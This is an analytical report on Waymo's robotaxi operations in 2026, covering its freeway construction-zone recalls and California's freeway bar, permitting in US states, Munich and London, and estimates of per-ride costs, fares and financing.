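The first cases in Waymo's recall report happened in Phoenix. On April 11, 2026, a car drove past ramp closure signs into a planned construction zone, and this happened five more times on April 19. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars recognised and responded to closures. On May 18, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Elliot Slade, a passenger in one of those cars, said the car "started freaking out" as the lanes merged, according to The Washington Times (2026).

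Waymo halted freeway driving the next day. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives two causes, which could occur together. The software sometimes failed to recognise a construction zone, and sometimes prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards over staying out of the zone. The clusters are typical of a shared fault. When a person misses a sign, the next driver usually sees it, but several cars with the same software can all miss it.

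Waymo reported the recall on June 12, according to NHTSA, and updated the cars between June 16 and 29. The new software recognised construction zones better, gave them higher priority and slowed the car if it might be in one. Waymo also improved its advance information about planned closures and made it easier for remote staff to help a car that had entered one. It began putting cars back on freeways on June 25 and fully ended the pause at the end of July.

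#### Eleven more entries in the autumn

Between October 1 and November 6, Waymo recorded eight more incidents involving closed freeway lanes. On November 6 it updated the software again so its cars would encounter fewer closed lanes. Three days later, three cars entered freeway lanes that crews had closed with cones. Waymo said none of the 11 incidents caused a collision or an injury.

The June update does not seem to have reduced the problem much. Waymo's recall report describes 13 entries in the 38 days from April 11 to May 18, and the company recorded 11 in the 40 days from October 1 to November 9. The update may have helped more than these counts suggest, because the report also mentions unspecified "other events" in the spring and a larger fleet may have driven more freeway miles in the autumn. But if the update had largely worked, the number of entries should have dropped much more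 clearly.

#### California's bar and the nationwide pause

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues the state's permits for driverless cars, barred Waymo from freeways on November 11. The order applies to Waymo's permits for deployment and driverless testing, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). The DMV called the freeway driving an "imminent hazard to public safety" because cars kept entering active construction zones despite earlier corrective action. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reported that the DMV cited the highway patrol incident and another in which three cars entered a closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame.

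The Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) dates the Highway 101 entry to November 5, while the recall report says three cars entered closed lanes on November 9, after the November 6 update. These may be two separate incidents, or one of the dates may be wrong.

The ban became public on November 17. Waymo said the same day that it had also restricted freeway driving in its other markets while it evaluated its performance. The pause affected all five areas with freeway service (the Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix, Miami and Austin), according to Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, called it the second such halt of the year in California.

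Waymo filed the closed-lane recall two days later. By November 30 it still had no fix and was keeping its cars off freeways as an interim remedy. At the start of December it was working with California officials on a return. The bar is a larger setback than the spring halt because Waymo can no longer decide alone when to return to freeways in California.

### Whether the fixes keep up with growth

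A Waymo spokesperson called the November recalls "standard steps in our rigorous safety approach" to refining the technology as it expands. On this view, a large fleet encounters situations that did not come up in testing, and each correction then protects every car. The gate collisions support that account, since Waymo identified the problem, updated the software, and has not issued another recall over gates or chains.

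More driving also produces more incidents, even if the cars get no worse. A failure that occurs once in ten million miles would happen about every five weeks at the two million miles a week Waymo drove in October 2025, and about every two and a half weeks at the nearly four million miles a week it averaged in the first half of 2026. A run of headlines is therefore weak evidence that the software has got worse, although The Next Web (2026) observed that each failure matters more to regulators as the fleet grows.

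School buses run twice a day in term time and road crews close freeway lanes every week, so both situations are common. Waymo's tests before the August 2025 release missed a fault that appeared within days of wide use. Incidents involving school buses, floodwater and freeway construction continued after Waymo's first fix for each. Meanwhile, the number of cars covered by its recalls rose from 3,067 in December 2025 to 4,488 in November 2026, and the company opened in ten more cities.

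On freeways, the record supports the critics. Waymo had the chance to test its remedy during a halt, a recall and a gradual return, yet its cars were entering closed lanes about as often in October as in April. A smaller fleet with the same software would have made the same mistake less often, so growth alone is not the cause. The more precise criticism is that Waymo returned to freeways before showing that the remedy worked. It was also slower to halt freeway driving in the autumn. In May it did so the day after seven cars entered a construction zone, but in November its cars were still on freeways after eight incidents in five weeks.

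The school bus record is harder to interpret because the first update may well have corrected the fault it addressed, while wrong answers from remote staff and perhaps other causes produced new violations. NHTSA's recall query could settle this if the agency publishes how many incidents occurred, and how many stopped buses the cars encountered, before and after the update.

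## Getting permission to operate in US states and in Munich

In the United States, a federal agency, NHTSA, regulates the vehicle, but each state decides whether a car may drive without a human and whether a company may charge for the ride. Waymo's 15 cities are in eight states, so it works under eight sets of rules. In Germany, a federal agency approves the vehicle, a state authority approves the streets it may use, and the company also needs a passenger-transport licence. Waymo plans to open in Munich in late 2027, but in late August 2026 it still lacked the approvals. It had planned to open in London in September 2026, but by mid-October no company had applied for a permit there.

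### California's two permits

The DMV decides whether a car may drive itself on California's public roads. It issues separate permits for tests with a safety driver, tests without one, and deployment, which means use by the public. For a deployment permit, a company must specify the roads, speeds and weather its cars can handle, certify that the cars are safe in those conditions, and show that it can pay $5 million in damages. The company needs a new approval to expand its territory.

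The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides whether Waymo may carry passengers and charge them. It requires a passenger safety plan, and opponents can file protests before it rules.

The two approvals can come months apart. In November 2025, the DMV approved a much larger territory for Waymo, including San Diego and Sacramento. The CPUC approved 18 counties about nine months later, on August 14, 2026, and Waymo opened in San Diego 18 days after that. The wait did not delay the opening by the full nine months, because Waymo's cars in San Diego still had specialists on board in early July. It more clearly cost Waymo fares on the Ojai, which carried Californians for free until the CPUC ruled.

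Neither agency sets a general limit on the number of cars, but the DMV can restrict a permit when something goes wrong. In August 2023 it told Cruise to halve its San Francisco fleet after a crash with a fire engine. It suspended the company's driverless permits that October, after a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian. In November 2026 the DMV imposed a milder restriction on Waymo, barring its cars from freeways but not from city streets.

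### Arizona, Texas and Nevada

Arizona requires much less. A company must certify in writing that its cars can obey traffic law and reach a safe stop if the system fails, and it must give the police a plan for dealing with the cars. No state official has to approve the cars or the service area first. To charge for rides, Waymo obtained a ride-hailing permit in January 2018, the kind that Uber and Lyft hold. The light rules, wide roads and dry weather help explain why Waymo chose the Phoenix suburbs for its first commercial service later that year.

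Texas did not require a permit for driverless cars until late May 2026. A 2017 state law allowed any car that was registered, insured and able to obey traffic law, and Waymo opened in Dallas, Houston and San Antonio under that law in February. Companies now need an authorisation from the state's motor vehicle department under a law passed in 2025. They still certify for themselves that they meet most of the requirements, and they must file a plan for emergency crews. More importantly, the department can now suspend or restrict a company whose cars endanger the public.

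Nevada's rules fall between those of Texas and California. Its motor vehicle department deals with the cars, and the Nevada Transportation Authority licenses companies that carry passengers in them. The state has reportedly capped Waymo at 1,000 cars in Clark County, which includes Las Vegas. Waymo opened there with a few dozen, so the cap would not have limited its launch. At the density of Waymo's Los Angeles fleet, about 7.5 cars per square mile, the 24-square-mile Las Vegas service area would need about 180 cars. Waymo would have to cover about 130 square miles at that density to reach 1,000. The cap would matter only if Las Vegas became one of Waymo's largest markets, like San Francisco, where it had more than 1,200 cars in September.

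| State | What Waymo needs for driverless paid rides | Position in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Arizona | Its own written certification and a ride-hailing permit | Open in Phoenix |
| Texas | A state authorisation, based mainly on the company's certifications | Open in four cities |
| Nevada | Approval for the cars and a passenger-service permit | Open in Las Vegas, with a reported cap of 1,000 cars |
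| California | A DMV deployment permit and a CPUC deployment permit | Open in three regions, but barred from freeways from November |
| New York | A change in state law | Closed |
| Massachusetts | A change in state law | Closed |

Florida, Georgia and Tennessee also have permissive laws. Ten of Waymo's 15 cities are in these three states, Arizona and Texas, so light rules make it easier to open in new places. They matter less for the size of the service. California has the most demanding process of the states where Waymo operates, yet it accounted for about 70% of Waymo's rides in 2025. Slow permitting can therefore still allow a large business, but Waymo can't operate in a state that offers no legal route.

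### What cities can decide

American cities have little say over whether robotaxis operate on their streets. Texas law forbids cities to regulate automated driving, so after Waymo's cars passed stopped school buses in Austin, the school district could only ask the company to keep away from schools at drop-off and pick-up times. In California, San Francisco's transport and fire officials opposed round-the-clock paid service in 2023, but the CPUC approved it three to one. A bill to give California's cities more control failed the following year.

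Cities and counties control some of the property a robotaxi service needs. Airports decide who may pick up passengers at the terminal, and Clark County owns the Las Vegas airport that Waymo began serving in October. Cities also decide where cars may stop at the kerb, which streets close for an event and, through planning rules, where a company can build a depot.

California's cities gained two more powers on July 1, 2026. Emergency officials can send a robotaxi company an electronic message to clear or avoid an area, and the company has two minutes to pass the instruction to its cars. Police can also issue a notice to the company when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. The emergency messages address the problem that San Francisco's emergency departments raised after the power cut of December 2025. However, they work only if the cars can move, and many of the cars in the power cut were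 waiting for remote help.

State control suits Waymo because one decision can open many cities, though it can also affect them all, as the DMV's freeway order did.

### New York and Boston

New York State requires drivers to keep a hand on the steering wheel, and its exception for testing automated cars requires a licensed person in the driver's seat. New York City has its own testing permit, and in August 2025 it allowed Waymo to test up to eight cars in parts of Manhattan and Brooklyn with a specialist at the wheel. The cars could not carry paying passengers. Carrying them would require licences from the city's Taxi and Limousine Commission.

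In January 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul proposed allowing limited robotaxi services in New York State outside New York City, the country's largest taxi market. She withdrew the plan in February because it lacked support in the legislature.

Massachusetts also has no law that allows a commercial service without a human driver, so Waymo can map Boston and drive there with staff but cannot open to the public. City councillors have considered requiring a human safety operator in every automated car, which would rule out robotaxis.

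No official in either city has the authority to issue Waymo a permit, so better driving alone would not get it one. Waymo has to persuade legislators, who also hear from drivers and their unions.

### What German law requires

Germany already has the law that New York and Massachusetts lack. A 2021 act added rules for Level 4 cars to the Road Traffic Act, and a 2022 regulation set out the procedures. According to *Robotaxis in Deutschland* (Kizilirmak, 2026), a company needs vehicle approval, an approved operating area, road registration and a passenger-transport licence to run a commercial service. The company also needs a qualified person to supervise the cars.

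#### The vehicle

The Federal Motor Transport Authority (KBA) grants the operating permit on the manufacturer's application. Under the 2021 act, the car must be able to drive and obey traffic law within its operating area without a person intervening. If it could continue only by breaking a traffic rule, or if it loses its radio link to the supervisor, it must stop in the safest place it can find and switch on its hazard lights.

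The act also requires the car's system to put human life above property when an accident is unavoidable. If the system cannot avoid endangering one person or another, it may not choose between them by personal characteristics such as age or sex.

Waymo would have to prove these abilities for a car whose body comes from another company. The KBA will therefore need evidence about how the Waymo Driver works with that car's brakes, steering and power supply, and the carmaker may be the only one with some of that evidence.

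#### The operating area

The second approval is for particular streets, and the authority that Bavaria designates has to check whether the approved car can handle them. Waymo can't operate in Germany with a permit for the car alone, and it needs another approval to expand its service area. The DMV makes both decisions in California, but different levels of government make them in Germany, so Berlin would have to approve its own streets even if Waymo used the same car there as in Munich.

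#### The technical supervisor

Every driverless car in Germany needs a "technical supervisor", a person who can remotely switch off the automated driving and approve manoeuvres. The supervisor doesn't have to watch the car continuously. When the car cannot continue without breaking the rules, it proposes a manoeuvre and sends the supervisor the data needed to judge it. The supervisor can approve the manoeuvre, but the car must not carry it out if it would endanger someone.

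Waymo's remote assistance already works in much the same way, since its agents advise and the car checks the advice, but the staffing would have to change. Under the 2022 regulation, a supervisor needs training on the vehicle, a suitable driving licence, and either an engineering degree or a state technician's qualification in a relevant field. About half of Waymo's agents are in the Philippines and hold Philippine licences, so the company could not simply have them supervise cars in Munich too.

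Supervision should not cost much at first, because one supervisor can oversee several cars and the act sets no fixed ratio. At Waymo's worldwide average of one agent for every 43 cars, a fleet of 100 would need two or three supervisors at a time, or about ten full-time staff to cover the week. Routine checks may add more to the cost of the fleet, because the regulation requires an extended check of each car every day before it starts work and a full inspection every 90 days.

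The owner's liability insurance must also cover the technical supervisor. In September Waymo partnered with Allianz, a large insurer based in Munich, according to ntv's *Waymo plant Robotaxi-Start in München und Berlin* (2026). Insurance is one of the easier conditions to meet in advance, because it doesn't depend on how an authority judges the driving.

#### The passenger-transport licence

The first three approvals allow the car to drive, but Waymo also needs a licence under the Passenger Transport Act to sell rides. The act has separate categories for taxis, hire cars and pooled services in which strangers share a vehicle. Waymo did not name a category in its Munich announcement, and the choice would affect how the service works.

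Taxis generally charge fares set by the local authority and have to accept passengers within their area. Hire cars, the category that most Uber drivers in Germany use, can set their own prices. After each trip, though, a hire car has to return to its base unless it has already received another booking. Some longer trips are exempt.

That rule would be awkward for Waymo, because a hire car in Munich could not cruise while waiting for a booking. In California, Waymo's cars drive most of their empty miles with no ride assigned, partly to be near the next passenger. To operate in Munich, Waymo would need bases close to its busiest districts or a licence in another category. A pooled service would avoid the problem, but most Waymo passengers are used to having the car to themselves.

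#### The EU limit on vehicle numbers

Waymo could also seek approval under EU rules adopted in 2022, and that approval would be valid in other member states. Those rules apply to small series, so a manufacturer can register no more than 1,500 passenger cars of one type a year across the EU. The European Commission has said it wants to ease this limit.

The limit would not restrict an opening in Munich. In September 2026, San Francisco was Waymo's only US region with more than about 900 cars, and most of the new regions had dozens. The limit could become a problem if Waymo used the same car in Munich, Berlin and Madrid and tried to add thousands a year. A permit under the German act avoids the EU limit but is valid only in Germany.

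### Waymo's plan for Munich

Waymo's plan for Munich, announced on August 25, 2026, follows the same stages as in an American city: manual mapping, tests with specialists at the wheel, and public rides towards the end of 2027.

Each stage needs a different level of permission. Manual driving needs little more than a registered car and a licensed driver. Testing the automated system requires a separate permit under the 2021 act, also issued by the KBA, and someone must supervise the car on site. Only the last stage needs all the approvals for a commercial service.

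Waymo had set up a German company in Munich in May, according to *Waymo nimmt bald Testfahrten in München auf* (Herger, 2026). *Waymo bringt Robotaxis nach Deutschland* (Hesse, 2026) noted that the regulatory approvals were still outstanding on the day of the announcement. Waymo said it was discussing them with local, state and federal officials. Whether it opens on time will depend on these approvals, and it had not announced receiving any.

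Waymo has not named the car it will use for the public service either. Jaguar sold the I-Pace in Europe for years, so the basic car already has European approval, and Waymo has used it in London. But Waymo can't buy new ones, so it would have to take cars from its US fleet or use any it has in reserve. Those could be enough for tests and a small launch.

The Ojai is the more likely choice for a service that is meant to grow. Its base vehicle would need approval for European roads. Under rates set in 2024, the EU also charges the ordinary 10% duty plus an anti-subsidy duty of 18.8% on electric cars that Geely builds in China. On a declared value of $38,000, that comes to about $10,900, less than a quarter of the $48,450 in duty that Waymo pays in the United States. The Hyundai Ioniq 5 is a third possibility, but by the summer of 2026 it had not started carrying the public even in the US.

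### Politicians and rivals in Munich

The federal and Bavarian governments both welcomed the plan. Christian Hirte, a parliamentary state secretary in the Federal Ministry of Transport, took it as evidence that Germany offers legal certainty and that regular driverless services can work there. He also said Europe should develop its own systems rather than only use foreign ones. Florian Herrmann, who heads the Bavarian State Chancellery, promised to reduce bureaucracy and wanted a quick move from tests to everyday use.

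These statements appeared in Waymo's own announcement, so they were unlikely to be critical. They still matter because the KBA falls under the federal transport ministry and Bavaria designates the authority responsible for the operating area. Political support can speed up an application, but officials must still apply the same legal tests.

The announcement quotes nobody from Munich's city government, even though the city's public order department issues taxi and hire-car licences. Munich has less power than the KBA over whether the technology is safe enough, but more than Austin or San Francisco has over whether a company can sell rides. Waymo tried to address one likely concern by promising to complement public transport, cycling and walking. But its cars in California drove almost half their miles empty in the third quarter of 2026, so the city has good reason to ask how Waymo would keep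 that promise.

Waymo may not be the first to open in Munich. Uber and the Chinese self-driving company Momenta announced in September 2025 that they would test Level 4 cars there in 2026, at first with safety operators on board. Euronews' *After Uber, Waymo to launch the EU's first robotaxis in Munich* (2026) put Uber's plan ahead of Waymo's in its headline. People in Munich already use Uber's app, but Waymo has far more experience running cars without anyone at the wheel.

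BMW, which is based in Munich, is not competing in the robotaxi market. It said it was concentrating on private cars, according to Abendzeitung's *Robotaxis in München* (2026). Ferdinand Dudenhöffer, a German car industry analyst, suspected less flattering reasons. BMW's decision leaves the American and Chinese companies to compete in its home city, the outcome Hirte hoped Europe could avoid.

German companies are working on robotaxis elsewhere, including Volkswagen's subsidiary MOIA in Hamburg. Kizilirmak found in September that Level 4 services in Germany were still mostly tests and pilots, and saw this as a natural result of a system that puts proof of safety before rapid growth. That is a fair defence of the law, but five years after the act, no company has shown how long the whole route to a large commercial service takes.

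### London as a test of the timetable

Waymo's London plan shows how far a date can slip when it depends on permits. In October 2025, Waymo (2025) promised driverless rides in the city the following year, with a supportive statement from the UK transport secretary. In January 2026 it said it planned to start a pilot in April and a public service as early as September, according to Road Safety GB's *Waymo aims for September launch for driverless taxis* (2026). The government had said only that it would change the regulations in the second half of 2026.

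| Planned date | Plan | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Spring 2026 | The government expects the first robotaxi services | Companies could apply for permits from May 15 |
| April 2026 | Waymo starts a pilot | Waymo began automated driving with specialists at the wheel on April 14 |
| September 2026 | Waymo opens to the public | By mid-October no company had applied for a permit |

The technical work had largely kept pace. By April, Waymo's staff had driven tens of thousands of miles on London's roads and used the data to train the system in a simulated London (Waymo's *Autonomous driving in London* (2026)). The UK requires no special permit for tests without passengers. It has a voluntary code of practice, and someone with the right licence has to be ready to take control.

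A driverless service needs three approvals. The Vehicle Certification Agency has to list the car as safe to drive itself in London. The Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency (DVSA) has to issue a permit for an automated passenger service. Transport for London has to consent within six weeks of a formal request from the DVSA. Popa reported that none of the three was complete by late August.

#### Who held it up

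Anonymous sources blamed TfL, telling the Financial Times that it had refused to produce the guidelines companies needed, according to *Why driverless taxis aren't coming to London this year* (Kersley, 2026). Kersley spent two weeks interviewing people at TfL and the companies and found a more complicated story involving infighting at TfL, technical limits and politics at City Hall. TfL's director of strategy, Christina Calderato, said in July that she did not think TfL was "in a rush to get the guidelines out".

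TfL cannot be the whole explanation. According to *London, not Whitehall, should be in charge of 'robotaxi' rollout* (Wright, 2026), Waymo, Wayve with its partner Uber, and Lyft's Freenow with Baidu had not submitted formal applications by October 15. Without an application, the DVSA had nothing to ask TfL about, and the six weeks had not begun. The companies may, sensibly, have been waiting to learn what TfL would accept. But the vehicle listing is a national decision, and nobody had obtained a listing either.

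TfL can consent or refuse only once, and it can't attach conditions to the permit or withdraw it later. Calderato told the London Assembly that TfL has "no further ongoing role once vehicles are out on the street". TfL therefore has a reason to take its time and settle its questions about congestion, disabled access and emergency crews before it answers.

In *Automated passenger services permitting in London*, Connick (2026) defended the arrangement on behalf of the UK transport department. The Law Commissions, which advise on law reform, had recommended national permits so that safety standards would be the same everywhere and applied by people with the necessary expertise. Connick said in June that the government had no plans to change the roles.

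That is a good argument for judging the car's driving nationally. It is a weaker argument for setting rules on fleet size and empty miles nationally, because these affect London differently from a small town. Giving TfL a continuing say over both might speed up its consent, because TfL could accept a small service and correct problems later.

#### What Londoners and their politicians want

The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) recommended in October that the government transfer the permit power to TfL. The committee, whose elected members scrutinise the mayor's transport policy, had not heard enough evidence to welcome robotaxis. It doubted that Waymo's American safety record would carry over to London's more complex roads. One witness was Jeff Tumlin, who ran San Francisco's transport agency when robotaxis arrived there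 and questioned the companies' safety claims.

The doubt about American data is reasonable, because Waymo's crash figures compare its cars with American drivers, who have more fatal crashes per mile than British drivers. A robotaxi that drove equally well in both countries would therefore bring a smaller improvement in Britain. But the American record is strong evidence that the system can handle difficult city streets, which gives Waymo a better starting point than most of its competitors.

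A YouGov survey for the committee in June found that 42% of Londoners opposed robotaxis and 29% supported them. Almost none of the 1,053 people surveyed could have used one in London, and their opinions may change with experience, but for now they give politicians little reason to hurry. By November Mayor Sadiq Khan was lobbying for more powers over the cars and had raised the possibility of capping their number, according to EconoTimes' *Khan Seeks More Robotaxi Powers; London Assembly Urges TfL Fleet Cap* (2026).

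#### The cars that did start

Uber and Wayve began carrying passengers in London on September 3 under an older kind of permission. Their cars have private hire licences, so the law requires a human driver (Popa, *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*, 2026). TfL can license these cars itself, and has approved up to 15 of them for a one-year trial (London Assembly, *Transport Committee responds to TfL approval of supervised robocab service in London*, 2026).

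Kersley counted 12 cars at the launch, on an app with 45,000 other licensed drivers. Even this tiny start gave Uber and Wayve paying passengers and experience with TfL. Waymo could in principle have done the same, but it would have had to pay a driver for every car, and the rides would not have demonstrated the driverless service it came to London to sell.

#### The position in December 2026

Driverless paid rides in London before the end of 2026 had become almost impossible. Even if a company had applied the day after Wright's report and the DVSA had contacted TfL immediately, TfL could have taken until the end of November to answer, and the company would still have needed the other two approvals. On December 3 the London Assembly was still calling for research into a different model, in which public transport would lead the use of self-driving technology.

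The full Automated Vehicles Act is due to take effect in the second half of 2027, and the current permits are meant as a pilot until then. If the government then gives TfL more power, companies may face new rules soon after learning the first set. Freenow and Baidu, which began tests in the London borough of Brent in July, expect to offer public rides in 2027 but have not said whether those will be driverless.

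### What London implies for Munich

Munich has a clear advantage over London because Germany's act and regulation have been in force for years, whereas Waymo set its London dates before companies could apply for a permit. Waymo has also allowed more time in Munich, about 16 months from announcement to opening compared with 11 in London.

In London, Waymo's cars began driving themselves six months after the announcement. If Waymo moves as fast in Munich, its cars will start driving themselves there in late February 2027, with specialists on board. That would leave about ten months to collect evidence, obtain the approvals and run the cars without specialists. Waymo took about a year in Denver to go from the first mapping cars to invited riders, so the timetable is realistic as far as the driving is concerned.

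The approvals are harder to predict. As in London, several authorities have to agree, and none has to meet Waymo's date. The return-to-base rule or the choice of car could cause delays largely unrelated to how well the system drives. The opening could easily slip to 2028. If service does start at the end of 2027, it will probably be small and limited to invited riders, as in most of Waymo's new American cities.

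An application to the KBA or an approved operating area would be better evidence of progress in Munich than more cars on the streets. In London, Waymo had cars on the streets for months before its September date passed.

### Berlin, Madrid, Tokyo and Singapore

Waymo is apparently also working to start operations in Berlin, according to ntv. EconoTimes reported that Spanish authorities have cleared the company to test in the country and that it aims to carry passengers in Madrid in 2027.

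Waymo's cars were on the road in Tokyo by October 2025, but the company has not opened a public driverless service there. In Singapore, it was still at the planning stage in the autumn of 2026.

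## The cost of a ride and the plan for 20,000 cars

In the latest large comparison of fares, from the winter of 2025–26, an average Waymo ride in the San Francisco Bay Area cost $19.69, $2.22 more than Uber. The car itself probably costs Waymo between $2.50 and $5.50 a ride, depending on how busy it is, while research and expansion cost far more. Waymo raised $21 billion in 2026 and reportedly wants 8,000 cars by the end of the year and 20,000 by the end of 2027. It had about 4,500 in mid-November, so it will almost certainly miss the first target. To reach the second, it would have to add cars about ten times as fast as it did between June and November.

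### What riders pay

Obi, an app that compares ride-hailing prices, analysed nearly 95,000 rides in San Francisco and the South Bay between late November 2025 and January 1, 2026. Axios' *Tesla's robotaxis win on price, lose on wait times* (2026) gives the average fares, and Obi (2026) published the medians. The changes since April 2025 come from The Rideshare Guy's *Weekly Roundup*:

| | Average fare | Median fare | Change in average since April 2025 |
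|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | $19.69 | $17.25 | −3.6% |
| Uber | $17.47 | $14.94 | +12% |
| Lyft | $15.47 | $12.99 | +7% |

Waymo once charged 30% to 40% more than its human-driven rivals, according to Sherwood News' *Tesla's Robotaxi is way cheaper than Uber, Lyft, or Waymo*. By the winter, its average fare was 13% above Uber's and 27% above Lyft's, and the premium had nearly disappeared on longer trips. The gap between Waymo's and Uber's average fares shrank by about $2.60, of which about $1.90 came from Uber's price rise.

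App fares normally exclude tips, so a passenger who tips an Uber driver 13% pays as much as a Waymo passenger. Human-driven fares have also kept rising. Gridwise's *Premium rides are boosting Uber and Lyft* puts the median Uber fare in the second quarter of 2026 at $18.01, up 10.3% in a year, and the median Lyft fare at $14.99, up 7.1%. These figures are not directly comparable to Obi's Bay Area sample, but if Waymo has held its prices since January, the remaining gap with Uber may be very small.

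Waymo's waiting times outside peak hours had fallen since the spring of 2025 and were often similar to Uber's and Lyft's, Sherwood News reported. Tesla's rides averaged only $8.17, but passengers waited longer for them. Tesla then had about 156 cars in the area, compared with roughly 1,000 for Waymo, and still paid a person to ride in each one. Axios thought Tesla was probably subsidising the rides. Tesla's fares are therefore poor evidence of what a robotaxi ride costs to provide, but they could still force Waymo to cut prices if Tesla puts many more cars on the road.

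Frequent riders can pay less through Waymo Premier, a $29.99-a-month subscription. It includes priority matching, free cancellations and 10% credits, according to *Waymo launches a $29.99/month subscription for its most frequent robotaxi riders* (Popa, June 2026). The credits alone cover the fee once someone spends $300 a month, or about 15 rides at the average Bay Area fare. Waymo offered the subscription first to invited riders in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix.

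### What the car adds to each ride

An Ojai costs about $111,450 if the self-driving hardware costs $25,000 and Waymo pays the correct duty of 127.5%. If the car gives 18 rides a day for five years, or 32,850 rides in total, the purchase price comes to $3.39 a ride, including $1.47 of import duty. At the 102.5% rate that some reports used, the car would cost about $102,000, or $3.10 a ride, including $1.19 of duty.

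The result depends heavily on how busy the car is. In September, Waymo's cars averaged roughly 24 rides a day in California and 11 elsewhere:

| Rides a day | Rides in five years | Car, per ride | Duty included in that |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 20,075 | $5.55 | $2.41 |
| 18 | 32,850 | $3.39 | $1.47 |
| 24 | 43,800 | $2.54 | $1.11 |

Waymo would therefore save more by increasing the number of rides each car gives than by avoiding the duty. Going from 11 rides a day to 24 saves $3.01 a ride, while abolishing the duty would save $2.41 a ride at 11 rides a day and $1.11 at 24. At 18 rides a day, the duty is about 7% of the average Bay Area fare, which helps explain why Waymo has kept importing the minivan.

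The five-year lifespan is an assumption. At the 170 miles a day that Waymo's cars averaged in California in the third quarter, an Ojai would cover about 310,000 miles in five years, which is high even for a taxi. If it lasted only three years, the cost at 18 rides a day would rise to $5.65 a ride. The cost figures also leave out resale value and interest.

### Energy, depots, remote staff and insurance

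Waymo publishes none of its running costs, so any estimate needs assumed prices. Some of the quantities are better known. In the third quarter of 2026, its cars in California drove 8.2 miles for each ride, including empty miles. In February, Waymo had about one remote agent on duty for every 43 cars. The rest of the assumptions below are round numbers for illustration:

| Cost | Assumption | 11 rides a day | 18 rides a day | 24 rides a day |
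|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | $111,450 over five years | $5.55 | $3.39 | $2.54 |
| Energy | 3 miles per kilowatt-hour, at 30 cents | $0.82 | $0.82 | $0.82 |
| Remote assistance | $25 an hour per agent | $1.27 | $0.78 | $0.58 |
| Cleaning, charging staff and depots | $40 a day per car | $3.64 | $2.22 | $1.67 |
| Insurance and repairs | $12,000 a year per car | $2.99 | $1.83 | $1.37 |
| Total | | $14.27 | $9.04 | $6.98 |

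The depot and insurance estimates are the least reliable. Doubling both would raise the total cost to about $13 a ride at 18 rides a day, still well below the average Bay Area fare. Energy and remote help would remain small by comparison even if the assumed electricity price or agents' pay were far off. The table omits payment fees, customer support, taxes, and whatever Waymo pays Uber and Lyft for their part in the service.

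Removing the driver saves Waymo less than the driver's full pay, because drivers use part of that pay to cover the car, fuel and cleaning, which Waymo has to pay for itself. Uber and Lyft drivers earned an average of $15.78 a trip before expenses in the second quarter, according to Gridwise. On these assumptions, Waymo would spend nearly $7 less than that per ride if its cars gave 18 rides a day, but only about $1.50 less if they gave 11. The saving on a typical Bay Area ride may be smaller still. Gridwise's average Uber fare, $24.62, is much higher than Obi's, so its sample probably includes longer or more expensive trips.

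Most of Waymo's mapping and research costs stay the same however many rides it gives. Waymo doesn't publish what it spends on them, but each $1 billion a year adds about $38 to the cost of a ride at half a million rides a week, and would add less than $8 at 2.5 million. That is the best financial argument for growing quickly. A busy car may already earn more than it costs to run, but Waymo needs many more of them to cover these costs.

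### Revenue and losses

The only official figures are for Alphabet's Other Bets segment as a whole. Its revenue rose by 8% in a year and its operating loss by about 46%. The figures for 2025 come from PYMNTS's *Pichai Says Gemini App Has 650 Million Downloads*:

| Other Bets | Third quarter 2025 | Third quarter 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $344 million | $372 million |
| Loss | $1.4 billion | $2.05 billion |

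Waymo's rides grew much faster than the segment's revenue. Hubbard found that its California rides rose by 53% over the same year, an increase of about 1.4 million in the quarter. At Obi's average fare, those extra rides alone would have brought in about $28 million, as much as the whole segment's increase. Waymo also grew in other states, so either its average fare was lower than Obi's figure or revenue at the segment's other businesses fell.

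Sacra, an investment research firm, estimates that Waymo's annualized revenue was $284 million at the end of 2025 and $355 million in February 2026. The first estimate looks low. At the 450,000 rides a week that Sacra gives for December, it implies an average fare of about $12, when Obi was finding fares of nearly $20 in the Bay Area. Fares are probably lower in other cities, but California supplied about 70% of Waymo's rides in 2025, so they would have to be much lower to bring the average down to $12. The February estimate implies an average of $15 to $17, which is more plausible.

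At half a million rides a week and $17 to $20 a ride, passengers would pay roughly $440 million to $520 million a year, before any share goes to Uber or Lyft. Waymo would then account for about a third of the segment's revenue.

Outsiders can't easily separate Waymo's loss from the results of the other businesses included in the $2.05 billion loss. Waymo gave about 6.5 million rides in the third quarter, so if it were responsible for the whole amount, it would have lost about $315 a ride. The true figure is probably lower, because the other businesses are likely to lose money too. The loss also includes spending on future cities, new cars and research, so it doesn't mean that one more ride costs Waymo $315.

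Alphabet can afford to lose $2.05 billion a quarter for a long time. It forecast capital spending of $175 billion to $185 billion for 2026 in its *2025 Q4 Earnings Call*, and a year of losses at that rate would be less than 5% of that spending.

### The equity round and the loan

The investment firm Dragoneer led Waymo's $16 billion share sale in February 2026, which valued the company at $126 billion. That was more than double the roughly $45 billion of October 2024 and about 250 times what passengers now pay Waymo in a year, so investors were counting on the service to grow far larger.

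In October, Waymo borrowed money for the first time. The asset managers Pimco, Blackstone and Sixth Street led the $5 billion loan, according to Dina (2026) in *‘Complement our equity financing with debt’*. Waymo had first sought just over $3 billion. Browning (2026) noted in *Waymo secures $5bn loan to accelerate robotaxi expansion* that Waymo's announcement gave no interest rate, repayment date or other terms.

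Bloomberg's unnamed sources put the loan's interest rate at 5.25 percentage points above the benchmark, the market rate to which lenders add their margin. The margin alone is about $260 million a year, or about $10 a ride at half a million rides a week. Each percentage point of the benchmark adds another $50 million a year, or nearly $2 a ride. With a running cost of $9 a ride and an average fare of $19.69, Waymo would have about $280 million a year left before research spending, and the margin on the loan would use up nearly all of it.

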